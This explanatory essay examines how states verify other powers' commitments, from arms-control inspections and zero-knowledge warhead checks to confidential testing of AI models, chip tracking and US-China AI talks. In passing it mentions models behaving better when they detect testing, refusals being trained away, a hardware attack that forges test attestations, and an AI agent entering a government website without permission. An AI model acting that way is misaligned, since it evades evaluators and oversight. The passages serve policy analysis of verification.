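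A laboratory game could test whether people trust the right protectors. Some players would act as great powers and could earn money by secretly trading away a partner, while their partners would decide whether to pay to protect themselves against this. The researchers would know who had made a secret trade, so they could count how often partners bought protection when they needed it and how often they bought it unnecessarily. But players would have little reason to doubt evidence certified by the experimenter, whereas a government would first have to decide whether to trust the inspectors.

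## What does disclosure cost, and can a claim be checked without revealing secrets?

A government that lets outsiders check its conduct also lets them see things it has good reason to hide. Inspectors who search a base for banned missiles learn how soldiers guard it, and the full record of a negotiation shows how far each side was willing to go. Even an honest great power may therefore refuse to give the evidence a third state wants. Inspectors and physicists have partly solved this problem by finding ways to confirm a claim without revealing the details behind it.

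### When inspections help an attacker

States spend heavily on weapons that they could agree to limit. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such agreements are rare because inspectors who can detect cheating also learn things that would be useful in a war. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain the rarity, because a state could dispel that fear by admitting enough inspectors. An arms deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or to build weapons that exploit what it has learned.

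Suppose a state gains 10 by arming undetected and loses 5 if the other side catches it. Monitoring deters it only if the chance of detection is at least two-thirds. Suppose also that, without inspections, an attack is worth 6 less to the monitoring state than peace, but that inspections reveal enough to make an attack worth 1 more for every 10 percentage points they add to the chance of detection. Once that chance passes 60%, the monitoring state would rather attack, so no level of inspection can both deter arming and keep the peace. If inspections revealed half as much, the monitoring state would prefer peace even if detection were certain, and the two states could make a deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states can always reach a deal if monitoring reveals nothing of military use, however tempting it is to cheat.

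Coe and Vaynman's best-known case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect his own life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see his palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but a visit would also show how his guards protected him. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programs also ran his personal security.

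American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. They reasoned like Grossman's buyers, who assume the worst of a silent seller, but disclosure was dangerous for Saddam whether or not he had weapons. Even full inspections might not have settled everything, because Iraq planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended, and inspectors could not have ruled out a restart.

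Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance. Britain did not want foreign inspectors to see how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

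In the early talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere," then decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed a narrower system, in which a sensor at a missile factory would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides judged the risk acceptable.

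Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important but does not show how often the trade-off prevents a deal elsewhere. Officials can also exaggerate the trade-off. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military secrets. Domestic politics may matter in other ways too. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty from events such as leadership changes can make arms control possible.

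The trade-off also limited what Iran's neighbors could learn from the 2015 nuclear deal. The deal allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not easy access to military bases, where inspectors might have gathered targeting information for a future American strike. A third state that asks its own protector for evidence is less threatening because it is unlikely to attack, but the protector may still worry that its ally will leak the evidence to the rival.

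### Lost compromises and alarmed allies

Openness can also prevent an agreement that would have helped the third state. Leaders who bargain in public have to defend each concession before they get anything in return, so they may take a hard line to satisfy supporters at home. Suppose each of two leaders has an 80% chance of accepting a compromise in private but a 50% chance in public. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both accept falls from 64% to 25%.

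This argument is stronger against publishing the terms than against showing them to the third state. In 1990 the powers negotiating German unification kept the details of their meetings private, yet Poland joined them when they discussed its border. A third state mainly needs to see the terms while it can still object, and the public does not have to see them at the same time. However, an unhappy third state may publish what it has learned.

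True information can also alarm the state that receives it. Britain had promised in the 1925 Treaty of Locarno to defend France against a German attack. When Britain considered arms inspections in the early 1930s, its First Lord of the Admiralty worried that they would expose the "bareness of the cupboard." In June 1933, a cabinet committee heard that France would conclude that "our obligation under Locarno was, in fact, of no use at all." Coe and Vaynman treat this fear as one of Britain's reasons for resisting inspections.

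Britain saw French alarm as a drawback of disclosure, but the alarm would probably have helped France, because a state that learns in time that its protector is weak can rearm or look for other allies. Disclosure does more harm when an adversary such as Germany also learns of the weakness, or when frightened states respond in ways that make them all less safe.

*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018) argues that revealing violations of nuclear nonproliferation rules can encourage more of them. News of a violation may persuade other states that violations are common and carry little stigma. It may also frighten the violator's neighbors into building nuclear weapons. Declassified American documents suggest that US leaders concealed violations when they thought a program was irreversible and expected publicity to make other states follow, but otherwise shared what they knew.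 A third state therefore cannot assume that its protector will report everything it learns about a rival, even when both allies want the rival to obey the rules. Carnegie and Carson add that frequent concealment can undermine confidence that anyone is enforcing the rules.

### Institutions that can keep secrets

During the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s, Western governments were reluctant to publish the intelligence they held about war crimes. After Germany released drone photographs, Serbian leaders had the evidence removed from mass graves. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this kind of problem a disclosure dilemma. A state wants others to know what it has found, but publishing it would let them change their behavior in ways that hurt the state.

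A government that removes the sensitive details from its evidence often fails to convince others, because what remains may be only its own claim about a matter in which it has a stake. Carnegie and Carson propose that the government instead share the evidence in confidence with an international organization that can keep secrets. The organization restricts access to a few staff members, has its experts compare the evidence with other sources, and publishes its conclusions without the sensitive details. The war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia adopted rules of this kind, and the United States then gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević.

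Such an institution can also make a refusal to disclose more informative, because an honest great power can no longer cite secrecy as its reason. In the earlier example of deals with a harm of 0 to 4, releasing the text did as much damage as 1.25 points of extra suspicion, and powers whose deals had a harm of 2 or more kept silent. Suppose a trusted body could read the text in confidence and announce only how harmful the deal was, and this reduced the damage from disclosure to 0.25. Powers whose deals had a harm of 2 or 3 would then do better by submitting the text, and only those with a harm of 4 would refuse.

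Almost half of international organizations have some process for handling confidential information, according to Carnegie and Carson. Their chapter *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020) finds that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. We would expect more sharing if the need for secrecy had been the obstacle. But Carnegie and Carson argue that the end of the Cold War made the reforms possible, and it also changed much else, so the fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to the reforms.

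A great power with a side deal still has no reason to submit it to a confidential institution. Carnegie and Carson expect states to withhold evidence against themselves and their friends even when an institution can keep it secret, and outsiders usually cannot tell what a state has withheld. Such institutions are therefore better at exposing a rival's violations than at showing that a protector's disclosure is complete.

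They also depend on third states trusting a process they cannot watch. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organization's systems. Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment think tank complained in *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) that specialists had been changing the IAEA's safeguards system without explaining the changes even to its member states. A third state may accept not seeing the evidence, but it should at least know how the institution reaches its conclusions.

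### Checking an object without seeing inside it

Under managed access, a host can protect secrets during a visit by limiting what inspectors see, but it must still help them answer the question they came with. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out how this works when one member suspects another of a violation. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It may restrict sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. It may also limit how many buildings the inspectors enter, while letting them choose which ones.

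If a site has ten buildings and inspectors may pick any three, they have a 30% chance of finding a banned chemical kept in a single building and about a 71% chance if it is spread over three. Managed access is therefore better at finding large programs than small ones. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so the strictest form of managed access remained untested in a real dispute.

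Nuclear warheads are harder to check because their design is secret. A neutron image could show an inspector whether a warhead is real, but it would also reveal the design. Engineers have usually proposed an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement and shows only a green or red light. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains why neither side can easily trust such a device. The inspector might use it to steal data, and the owner might tamper with it to make a harmless object look like a warhead.

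The Princeton physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston worked with the computer scientist Boaz Barak on a test that never records the secret. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser 2015).

In a 2012 paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser and his colleagues explain the principle with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties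 one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If the bags held 20 marbles each and the buckets 613, Bob counts 633 in both. He knows that the bags matched, but he cannot work out the 20 because he never learned the 613. If the bags differ, Alice can prepare one unequal pair to hide the difference, but this works only if Bob leaves that pair until last, which is a one in ten chance.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, apply this to a warhead that the host claims is identical to a reference warhead. The steps, which Glaser and Goldston (2015) set out in a later presentation, are as follows:

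1. The host secretly preloads two arrays of neutron detectors with a "negative" of the reference warhead's image. Where the warhead lets many neutrons through, the host preloads a low count, and where it blocks them, a high one.
2. The inspector randomly chooses which array to place behind the reference warhead and which behind the item under test.
3. A source fires neutrons through both objects, and the detectors add the new counts to the preloaded ones.
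4. The inspector reads both arrays. If the objects match, every detector shows about the same total and the image is blank. If they differ, the difference appears.

Suppose each detector should count 5,000 neutrons in total, and the part of the reference warhead in front of one detector lets 1,200 through. The host preloads that detector with 3,800. The inspector reads about 5,000 and learns neither the 1,200 nor the 3,800. If someone has removed plutonium from the test item and 1,500 neutrons get through, the detector reads about 5,300. Random variation in a count of 5,000 is typically about 70, so the extra 300 stands out.

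A host with a fake warhead could preload one array to match the fake, but would have to guess where the inspector would put that array. The host has an even chance of guessing right once and a 1 in 32 chance of guessing right five times in a row. Glaser and Goldston put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. The test also gives the host a reason to be honest, because a mismatch can expose the details the host wanted to hide.

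The physicists first tested the idea in 2012 with computer simulations that used a highly simplified model of a warhead's plutonium core. In the simulations, they could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the replacement of the metal with lead or plutonium dioxide. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe of Princeton and others, including Glaser and Goldston, showed experimentally that they could compare real objects without revealing sensitive information about them, as Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports. They used ordinary metal objects in place of warheads, so the experiment is better evidence for the physics than for two militaries being able to agree on a working procedure.

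The test shows only that two objects match. If the reference is a fake, an identical fake will pass, so the inspector needs another reason to trust the reference, such as having chosen it at random from missiles on active duty. Even if every warhead tested passes, the host may have others it has not declared.

### Testing an AI model in confidence

How severe the trade-off is for AI depends on what outsiders want to check. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks. They reason that a project to build it would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Their argument is less helpful for a model already in civilian use, because the same software may be useful to both a hospital and an attacker.

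Suppose an affected state fears that a foreign developer's model could help criminals shut down its power grid. The developer will not hand over the model, which would be valuable to competitors and dangerous if stolen. An evaluator has written tests but will not show them to the developer, which could train the model to pass them. They could proceed as follows:

1. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model. This is a short number that a public formula computes from the model's file. Changing a single digit in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one.
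2. The evaluator publishes a fingerprint of its tests, mixed with a secret random number so that nobody can identify the tests by guessing. It can't later claim to have used different ones.
3. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the tests and release only the score. Both inspect its code to make sure that it leaks neither the model nor the tests.
4. They load the encrypted model and tests into protected hardware, a processor designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading what is inside. The program checks both fingerprints and runs the tests.
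5. The hardware signs a statement that gives the two fingerprints, the program and the score. The affected state receives the statement and checks the signature.

If the hardware is sound, the affected state knows that the agreed program ran those tests on the model with that fingerprint and produced that score. The developer could not have swapped in a safer model under the same fingerprint, and the evaluator could not have made up the result.

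The affected state still cannot tell whether the developer's customers are using the model that was tested. The developer could test one model and sell another, or add tools and instructions that change what the tested model can do. Every update also produces a new fingerprint and needs a new test. One remedy is to record customers' requests and the answers they receive, rerun a random sample of the requests on the fingerprinted model inside protected hardware, and compare the answers. If 1% of the answers came from a different model, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The comparison is difficult because the same model can give slightly different answers on different machines. This check also covers only declared systems, and showing that no undeclared system exists is a separate problem.

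A genuine score can also mislead if there are too few tests or they measure the wrong thing. Suppose the model gives dangerous help in response to one request in 1,000. It would pass 500 random tests about 61% of the time, and the evaluator would need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to requests like those in the tests. An attacker might phrase requests differently or divide the work into harmless-looking steps, and the model might behave better than usual if it detected that it was being tested. The affected state could propose some of the tests, since it knows its own power grid best.

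The hardware is an information barrier of the kind that Glaser and his colleagues wanted to avoid. It holds the secrets, and the parties depend on it not to leak them or misreport the result. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues describe a prototype of such a system, which they used to run common safety tests on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. This showed that the method works on a real model, but Meta had already published the model and had no secrets to protect.

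In October of that year, researchers mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory and extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD machines. The Intel keys included those the hardware uses to sign its statements, which would let someone forge a result. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if it runs the test in its own data center. The parties would therefore need to guard the machine jointly or put it somewhere neither controls. The affected state would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be based in the country it is worried about.

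A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for trusted hardware by letting the developer prove mathematically that the fingerprinted model had produced a given answer, but such proofs take a lot of computing. In 2024 the designers of a system called zkLLM reported that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior, in just under 15 minutes. At that rate, a single machine would need about a month to prove 3,000 tests of one run each, and leading models are much larger. If proofs became faster, the affected state would no longer have to trust the chip, but it would still have to ask whether the tests were good and whether customers were using the same model.

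## How could a state that leads in AI reassure other states?

A confidential test can show what an AI model does today, but not what a government will do once it controls a far more powerful one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) imagine that the United States obtains AI that outperforms people at most or all mental tasks, well before any other country does. This might give it a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way with other states indefinitely, even nuclear-armed ones. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believed it was might attack first to stop the United States from gaining it. They therefore ask how the United States could convince rivals of its restraint, meaning that it would not threaten their survival even if it easily could.

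American companies, not the government, are currently building the most advanced systems. But Patell and Guest argue that the government could buy what it needs from them, and that rivals may not distinguish between the companies and the government. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

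Any promise of restraint faces two obstacles. First, AI could make the United States so powerful that today's penalties would no longer constrain it. An embargo that would hurt now might hardly matter to a country whose economy AI had multiplied. Second, a government's aims can change. Leaders leave office or change their minds, and a rival may suspect that anyone who comes close to dominance will start to want it. Nixon could not keep his promise to Thieu because he lost the power to do so, whereas here the rival worries that the United States will become too powerful to have to keep its word.

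Patell and Guest's appendix expresses the problem of changing aims as a formula. A rival that trusts the present government will refrain from attacking only if p ≤ c / V, where p is the chance that the government turns aggressive before it gains the advantage, c is what the rival would lose in a war, and V is what it would lose if the United States dominated it. The paper gives no numbers, so the figures here and below are illustrative. If the rival would lose 20 in a war and 100 under domination, it can tolerate at most a 20% chance. If each change of leadership has a 6% chance of bringing in an aggressive government, the total chance is about 17% after three changes, which is within the limit, and about 22% after four, which exceeds it.

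### Costs that an aggressive government would gladly pay

Patell and Guest examine Quek's four types of costly signal and find that sunk costs cannot show restraint in their model. Suppose that a war would also cost the United States 20, that an aggressive American government would gain 100 from dominating the rival, and that the rival will attack unless it sees the signal. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 120, because paying avoids the war and lets it gain the 100 later. An aggressive government would therefore pay any amount that a restrained one would.

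Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the government must pay them whether or not it later attacks. The result holds only for costs that don't change the country's future power. If the United States dismantled data centers it would need to dominate others, it would give up some of its ability to attack as well as money.

A public promise restrains a government by exposing it to a penalty if it breaks its word. Everyone in the model would see a betrayal, so the promise holds if the penalty is at least as large as the gain. But it is hard to see who would impose a penalty of 100. American voters might not mind a broken promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country profited from it. Other governments usually punish a state by refusing to deal with it later, and a dominant state might not need them. Patell and Guest think the country would still lose something, because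 ruling by force would mean giving up the chance to prosper as an admired leader, but they doubt that this loss would be enough to make the promise hold.

Even with a large enough penalty, the rival would usually learn nothing about the government's character, because both kinds of government would make and keep the promise. The exception in the model is an aggressive government that fears losing its lead so much that it would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused. If the penalty were at least 120, that government would refuse to make the promise. The rival would then learn that the government is aggressive, but it would respond by going to war, which everyone had hoped to avoid.

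### Assets the leader would forfeit

Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising. The United States could hand valuable assets to an independent party, which would return them or let the United States keep using them only as long as the United States kept its commitment. In their model, this restrains an aggressive government if its gain from domination, D, is no greater than the value of what it would forfeit, m (D ≤ m). If the gain were 100, for example, the deposit would have to be worth at least 100.

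The growth of American power threatens this arrangement too. If AI made the United States ten times richer, a deposit might matter only a tenth as much to it as before. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts.

They also think changing aims threaten commitments backed by a penalty, but on their own payoffs, a large enough deposit would solve most of this problem. In setting their limit on p, they assume that a government that turned aggressive would attack, but one that stood to lose 120 and gain 100 would not. The deposit would fail only if a new government valued domination at more than 120.

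The timing of repayment is harder to settle. If the holder returns the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait for that date and then attack. Patell and Guest's best answer is to house many AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. Americans could use the chips remotely for as long as they liked, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A sufficiently powerful United States might try to take the chips back by force. But if the host was ready to destroy them at the first sign of an attack, the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

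No such deposit is likely soon. Patell and Guest say these ideas are far outside ordinary security policy, and are not sure the United States should accept them even if it could.

### When the rival is unsure

Reassurance is more likely to work if the rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. The same is true if the rival expects any advantage to be temporary, because the United States would then have to show restraint only until the rival caught up.

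Suppose the rival sees an 80% chance that the advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States would gain it if so, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it. The rival's overall estimate of the chance of domination is then 26%, above the 20% it can tolerate. If the United States can lower the rival's estimate that it would use the advantage from 40% to 30%, the overall chance falls to 19% and the rival has no reason to attack. If the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would gain it, the United States would have to lower that estimate to 20%.

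Several fairly weak measures could therefore be enough together. Patell and Guest propose appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. They would also give Congress more say over the use of force. Although Congress made Nixon's promise to fight less believable, its involvement could add credibility to a promise not to fight.

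Such laws would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end in a day. Presidents can also delay telling Congress about covert operations. New rules for AI-derived weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons would soon exist.

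Patell and Guest argue for this more hopeful result informally, without deriving it from their model. It is plausible, but it depends partly on rivals' doubts about whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States will get it. Those doubts may fade as AI improves, so measures that reassure rivals now may not be enough later.

### Taking the option away

The United States could make an attack very difficult or impossible instead of penalizing one, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Developers could build AI that cannot design devastating new weapons, or that refuses to do so even when its own government asks. They could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or that shut down when they enter another country's airspace.

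The technical objections are serious:

- Developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply train the refusals away.
- An AI that only does research might still invent something that its owners could use to dominate others. Preventing this could mean giving up much useful science.
- AI systems help to build their successors, so every generation would have to pass the restriction on to the next. A restriction that nobody could remove would also make mistakes harder to correct, and the same technique could lock in bad principles.
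- A weapon that fires only in response to an attack has to recognize one. Its owner would have reason to deceive it into firing first, and an enemy would have reason to deceive it into staying locked.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, propose building some of these limits into the chips themselves. A second processor, sealed in with each AI chip, could report what the chip had done or stop it from running forbidden computations. Aarne and Petrie discuss using these devices for sovereignty guarantees, which would assure other states that a leader's AI will not threaten their independence even if it becomes far more powerful than they are.

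A state that leads in AI could guarantee not to develop technology that would undermine nuclear deterrence, such as highly advanced missile defenses. This would protect states with nuclear weapons and allies under a nuclear umbrella. A broader guarantee not to deploy any powerful non-nuclear weapons that threaten others would also protect states without any nuclear deterrent.

Both would be very hard to verify. Nobody can list in advance every invention that might weaken nuclear deterrence, so inspectors might eventually have to monitor a country's entire research system. Under the broader guarantee, weapons would need to distinguish offense from defense, an idea that Aarne and Petrie rank among their most speculative. The hardware would also need close protection. Inspectors who thoroughly tested one in every thousand finished devices would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000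 compromised ones, but a single compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model from the protected system.

States that are behind in AI may not want a sovereignty guarantee even if it works. They have more bargaining power now than they will once the leader pulls further ahead, so Aarne and Petrie expect them to press early for a guarantee that preserves the balance of power, for example through limits on computing power, a right to use the leader's models, or a veto over new ones. A leader would much rather promise not to abuse its lead than give it up. Shared rules built into chips could also fail unevenly, because a state that secretly learned to disable them and then blocked any repair might be the only one not bound by them.

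### Known systems and unknown ones

To trust a foreclosure guarantee, other states would need to believe that the AI systems they know about lack the dangerous capability or the tendency to use it, and that there are no powerful systems they don't know about. The confidential tests described earlier address only the first claim.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks each claim into two parts. The table combines this account with points from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025).

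| What inspectors need to establish | Possible evidence | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer made its declared models in the way it claims | Records signed by the chips, or repeating a sample of the computations | Researchers on small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips |
| The declared models have the required properties | Tests run in confidence | Existing tests are a limited guide to risk |
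| Known data centers are not doing undeclared work on a large scale | Devices that read traffic between chips, and power meters | Small workloads can hide within the margin of error |
| There are no hidden data centers | Tracking chips from the factory, satellite images, whistleblowers and intelligence | A state may make chips in secret |

A state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to detect it, so Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by its weakest part. If inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting a violation at a known data center but a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, the system would have about a 30% chance of catching a determined cheat.

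Hidden systems pose the same problem as secret side letters, because a government can show inspectors what one team of researchers does but can't show that no other team is doing forbidden work. Harack and colleagues think the limited supply of chips offers a partial solution. The more of the world's AI chips inspectors can account for, the less computing power remains for secret projects.

But the accounting would have to be very complete. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data center chips in 2023, and they define large-scale use as running thousands of chips for several months. If inspectors traced 99.9% of 4 million chips, the missing 4,000 could still be enough for a large-scale violation. As chips and methods improve, a hidden project will need fewer chips to reach the same capability.

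The gap could have an innocent explanation, because companies lose some chips and smugglers take others. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could also divert chips to a secret data center and report them missing. As in Dye's problem, an honest government that keeps careless records would look the same as one that cheats. States could narrow the gap by agreeing early how to track chips and report losses.

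Even perfect chip tracking would be misleading if a country had secret chip factories. Harack and colleagues point out that this risk is limited, because money and skilled workers used for known factories are not available for hidden ones. Armed forces may also object to revealing where their chips are, but the same report describes hardware that would let inspectors monitor chips closely without learning their location.

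The two reports are fairly optimistic about the long run. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons. Baker and colleagues think that interviews and whistleblower programs could begin with little preparation, but nobody knows how well these would work against a state determined to hide something. Baker and colleagues also expect cheaters to find ways around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

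### From rivals to allies and middle powers

Patell and Guest write about adversaries. Extending their argument to allies and to middle powers (states with some influence but no leading AI industry of their own) is an inference and changes the argument.

In the example above, a restrained American government would give up as much as 20 for its rival's trust, because the rival could start a war that would leave the United States 20 worse off. South Korea or Brazil could not credibly threaten anything similar, so the same reasoning implies that the United States would give up much less for their trust. Some states have other leverage. Aarne and Petrie note that no country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced AI chips. The minority of states whose companies make an essential part could therefore ask for reassurance in return for continued supply.

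Allies also fear abandonment. Japan cannot infer from an American promise not to dominate anyone whether the United States would defend it, and some guarantees to a rival could make an ally less safe. For example, an American missile that shut down on entering Chinese airspace might reassure Beijing. But Japan relies partly on the threat of American retaliation against an attacker, so it would have reason to see that missile as a step toward abandonment.

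A middle power might host the chips that the United States deposited as security for its promise. The host would gain influence over both the United States and its rival, because it could confirm that the deposit was intact and would help decide when the United States had forfeited it. It would also become a target for an American government that meant to break its promise, and a rival that wanted the chips destroyed would put pressure on it.

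The hardware proposals raise the older fear of a side deal. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs that distrust each other could each design a processor and place both in every device, so that neither bloc could exploit a secret flaw in its own processor. States outside the blocs could rely on this design too, provided they trusted the blocs not to collude, but a third state that fears a bargain between Washington and Beijing doubts this. It would be safer if engineers it trusted could inspect the devices, or if changes to the rules also required its signature.

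### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Their previous talks on AI risk, in May 2024, led to an agreement later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the two governments then held no formal discussion of the subject for two years.

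China and the United States described the new dialogue differently. China's foreign ministry reported a "constructive exchange" on AI and gave no details of the agenda. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "AI protocols" and said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected them to begin within four to eight weeks, but China did not confirm that schedule at the time. Before the summit, the Chinese ambassador in Washington had suggested a wider discussion of safety. In September the White House fact sheet on Xi's visit also listed a dialogue on advanced AI.

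The two accounts from May do not contradict each other, but a third state could learn little from them about what the powers might promise. Even Bessent's narrow aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors could affect outsiders, because one way to pursue it is to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Universities and companies in countries without a leading AI developer may depend on these models, so a measure against terrorists could also reduce those countries' access to AI. Neither government announced such a plan, but an outside state would have good reason to ask about it before the terms were final.

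Some Chinese scholars argued for including other states, according to AI Safety in China. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that AI governance should not become a closed club of technological powers and must include the Global South. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed extending the agreement on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia and taking it to the United Nations. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, put more emphasis on the two powers, describing them as the only ones able to lead the rest of the world toward effective rules. None of these views is official policy, and none comes from the outside states themselves.

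Outside states could also look for evidence through the United Nations, whose Scientific Advisory Board has issued a brief on verifying advanced AI. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes verification as a way for independent parties to confirm how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. A UN body could share its findings with more countries than a bilateral committee would, but it would need the two powers to grant access to their developers and data centers.

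Reports of accidents may be the easiest part of the dialogue to share with third states. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, proposed a channel for reporting AI incidents and warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. Japan or India could make the same mistake, so the two powers would have their own reason to send such warnings to other governments. A warning would not require either power to reveal what they had agreed about anything else, but for that reason it would also not show a third state that there was no side deal.

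## What can affected states learn from AI developers' safety commitments?

An affected state, one exposed to an AI system built under another state's jurisdiction, has to judge the company that built the system as well as the other state's government. In June 2026 an AI agent of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, entered an Australian government website without permission. The Australian government learned of this almost twelve weeks later, in an email from OpenAI.

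A developer's promise is in some ways weaker than a great power's, because the developer answers to a home government that may be able to overrule the company's promises to foreigners. The home government's own checks may also be hidden. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine the most advanced models before release. Three months later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to publish the framework for these reviews. So even a foreign government that trusted American officials would have had trouble finding out what they were checking.

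A developer can also rewrite its own safety policy without the legislature or treaty partners that slow a government down. It also holds most of the evidence about whether it is keeping its commitments. In 2018, Seoul could see for itself that the joint exercises had stopped, but nobody outside a developer can observe an unreleased model running on the company's machines.

An AI developer usually wants customers in the affected state, so the state can fine it, sue it or shut it out of the market if it breaks a commitment. An ally has less recourse against a great power, because no court can penalize the great power for breaking its word. How much the affected state's recourse helps depends on the size of its market and on whether it finds out what the developer has done.

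### Claims that outsiders can check

Some of the early pressure for better evidence came from inside the industry. Miles Brundage and several of his co-authors on *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) worked at OpenAI. The paper argued that the ethical principles developers were publishing could not earn trust, because outsiders could not tell whether anyone followed them. It compared AI with aviation, where passengers rely on laws and institutions that keep aircraft safe, not on the manufacturer's publicity.

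"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" called on developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could turn out to be false and that evidence can support or contradict. Unlike "We build AI responsibly", the statement "An outside team tested this model for a month before release and found these faults" is verifiable, because the team and its records either exist or do not.

Developers have taken up some of the report's ten recommendations far more than others. In 2020 the report recommended only a task force to study how outside audits might work and who would pay for them. By late 2026 outside evaluators were working inside OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was a research goal in 2020, and an outside firm now does it during OpenAI's training runs. Secure hardware for confidential tests exists as a prototype. The report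 also recommended that developers account in detail for the computing power behind a single project, but in October 2026 Anthropic still considered such information too commercially sensitive to publish.

Brundage and colleagues warned that some important claims cannot be verified. They also thought verification would achieve little unless governments and standards bodies gave developers a reason to behave well.

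### Scoring the promises of 2023

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

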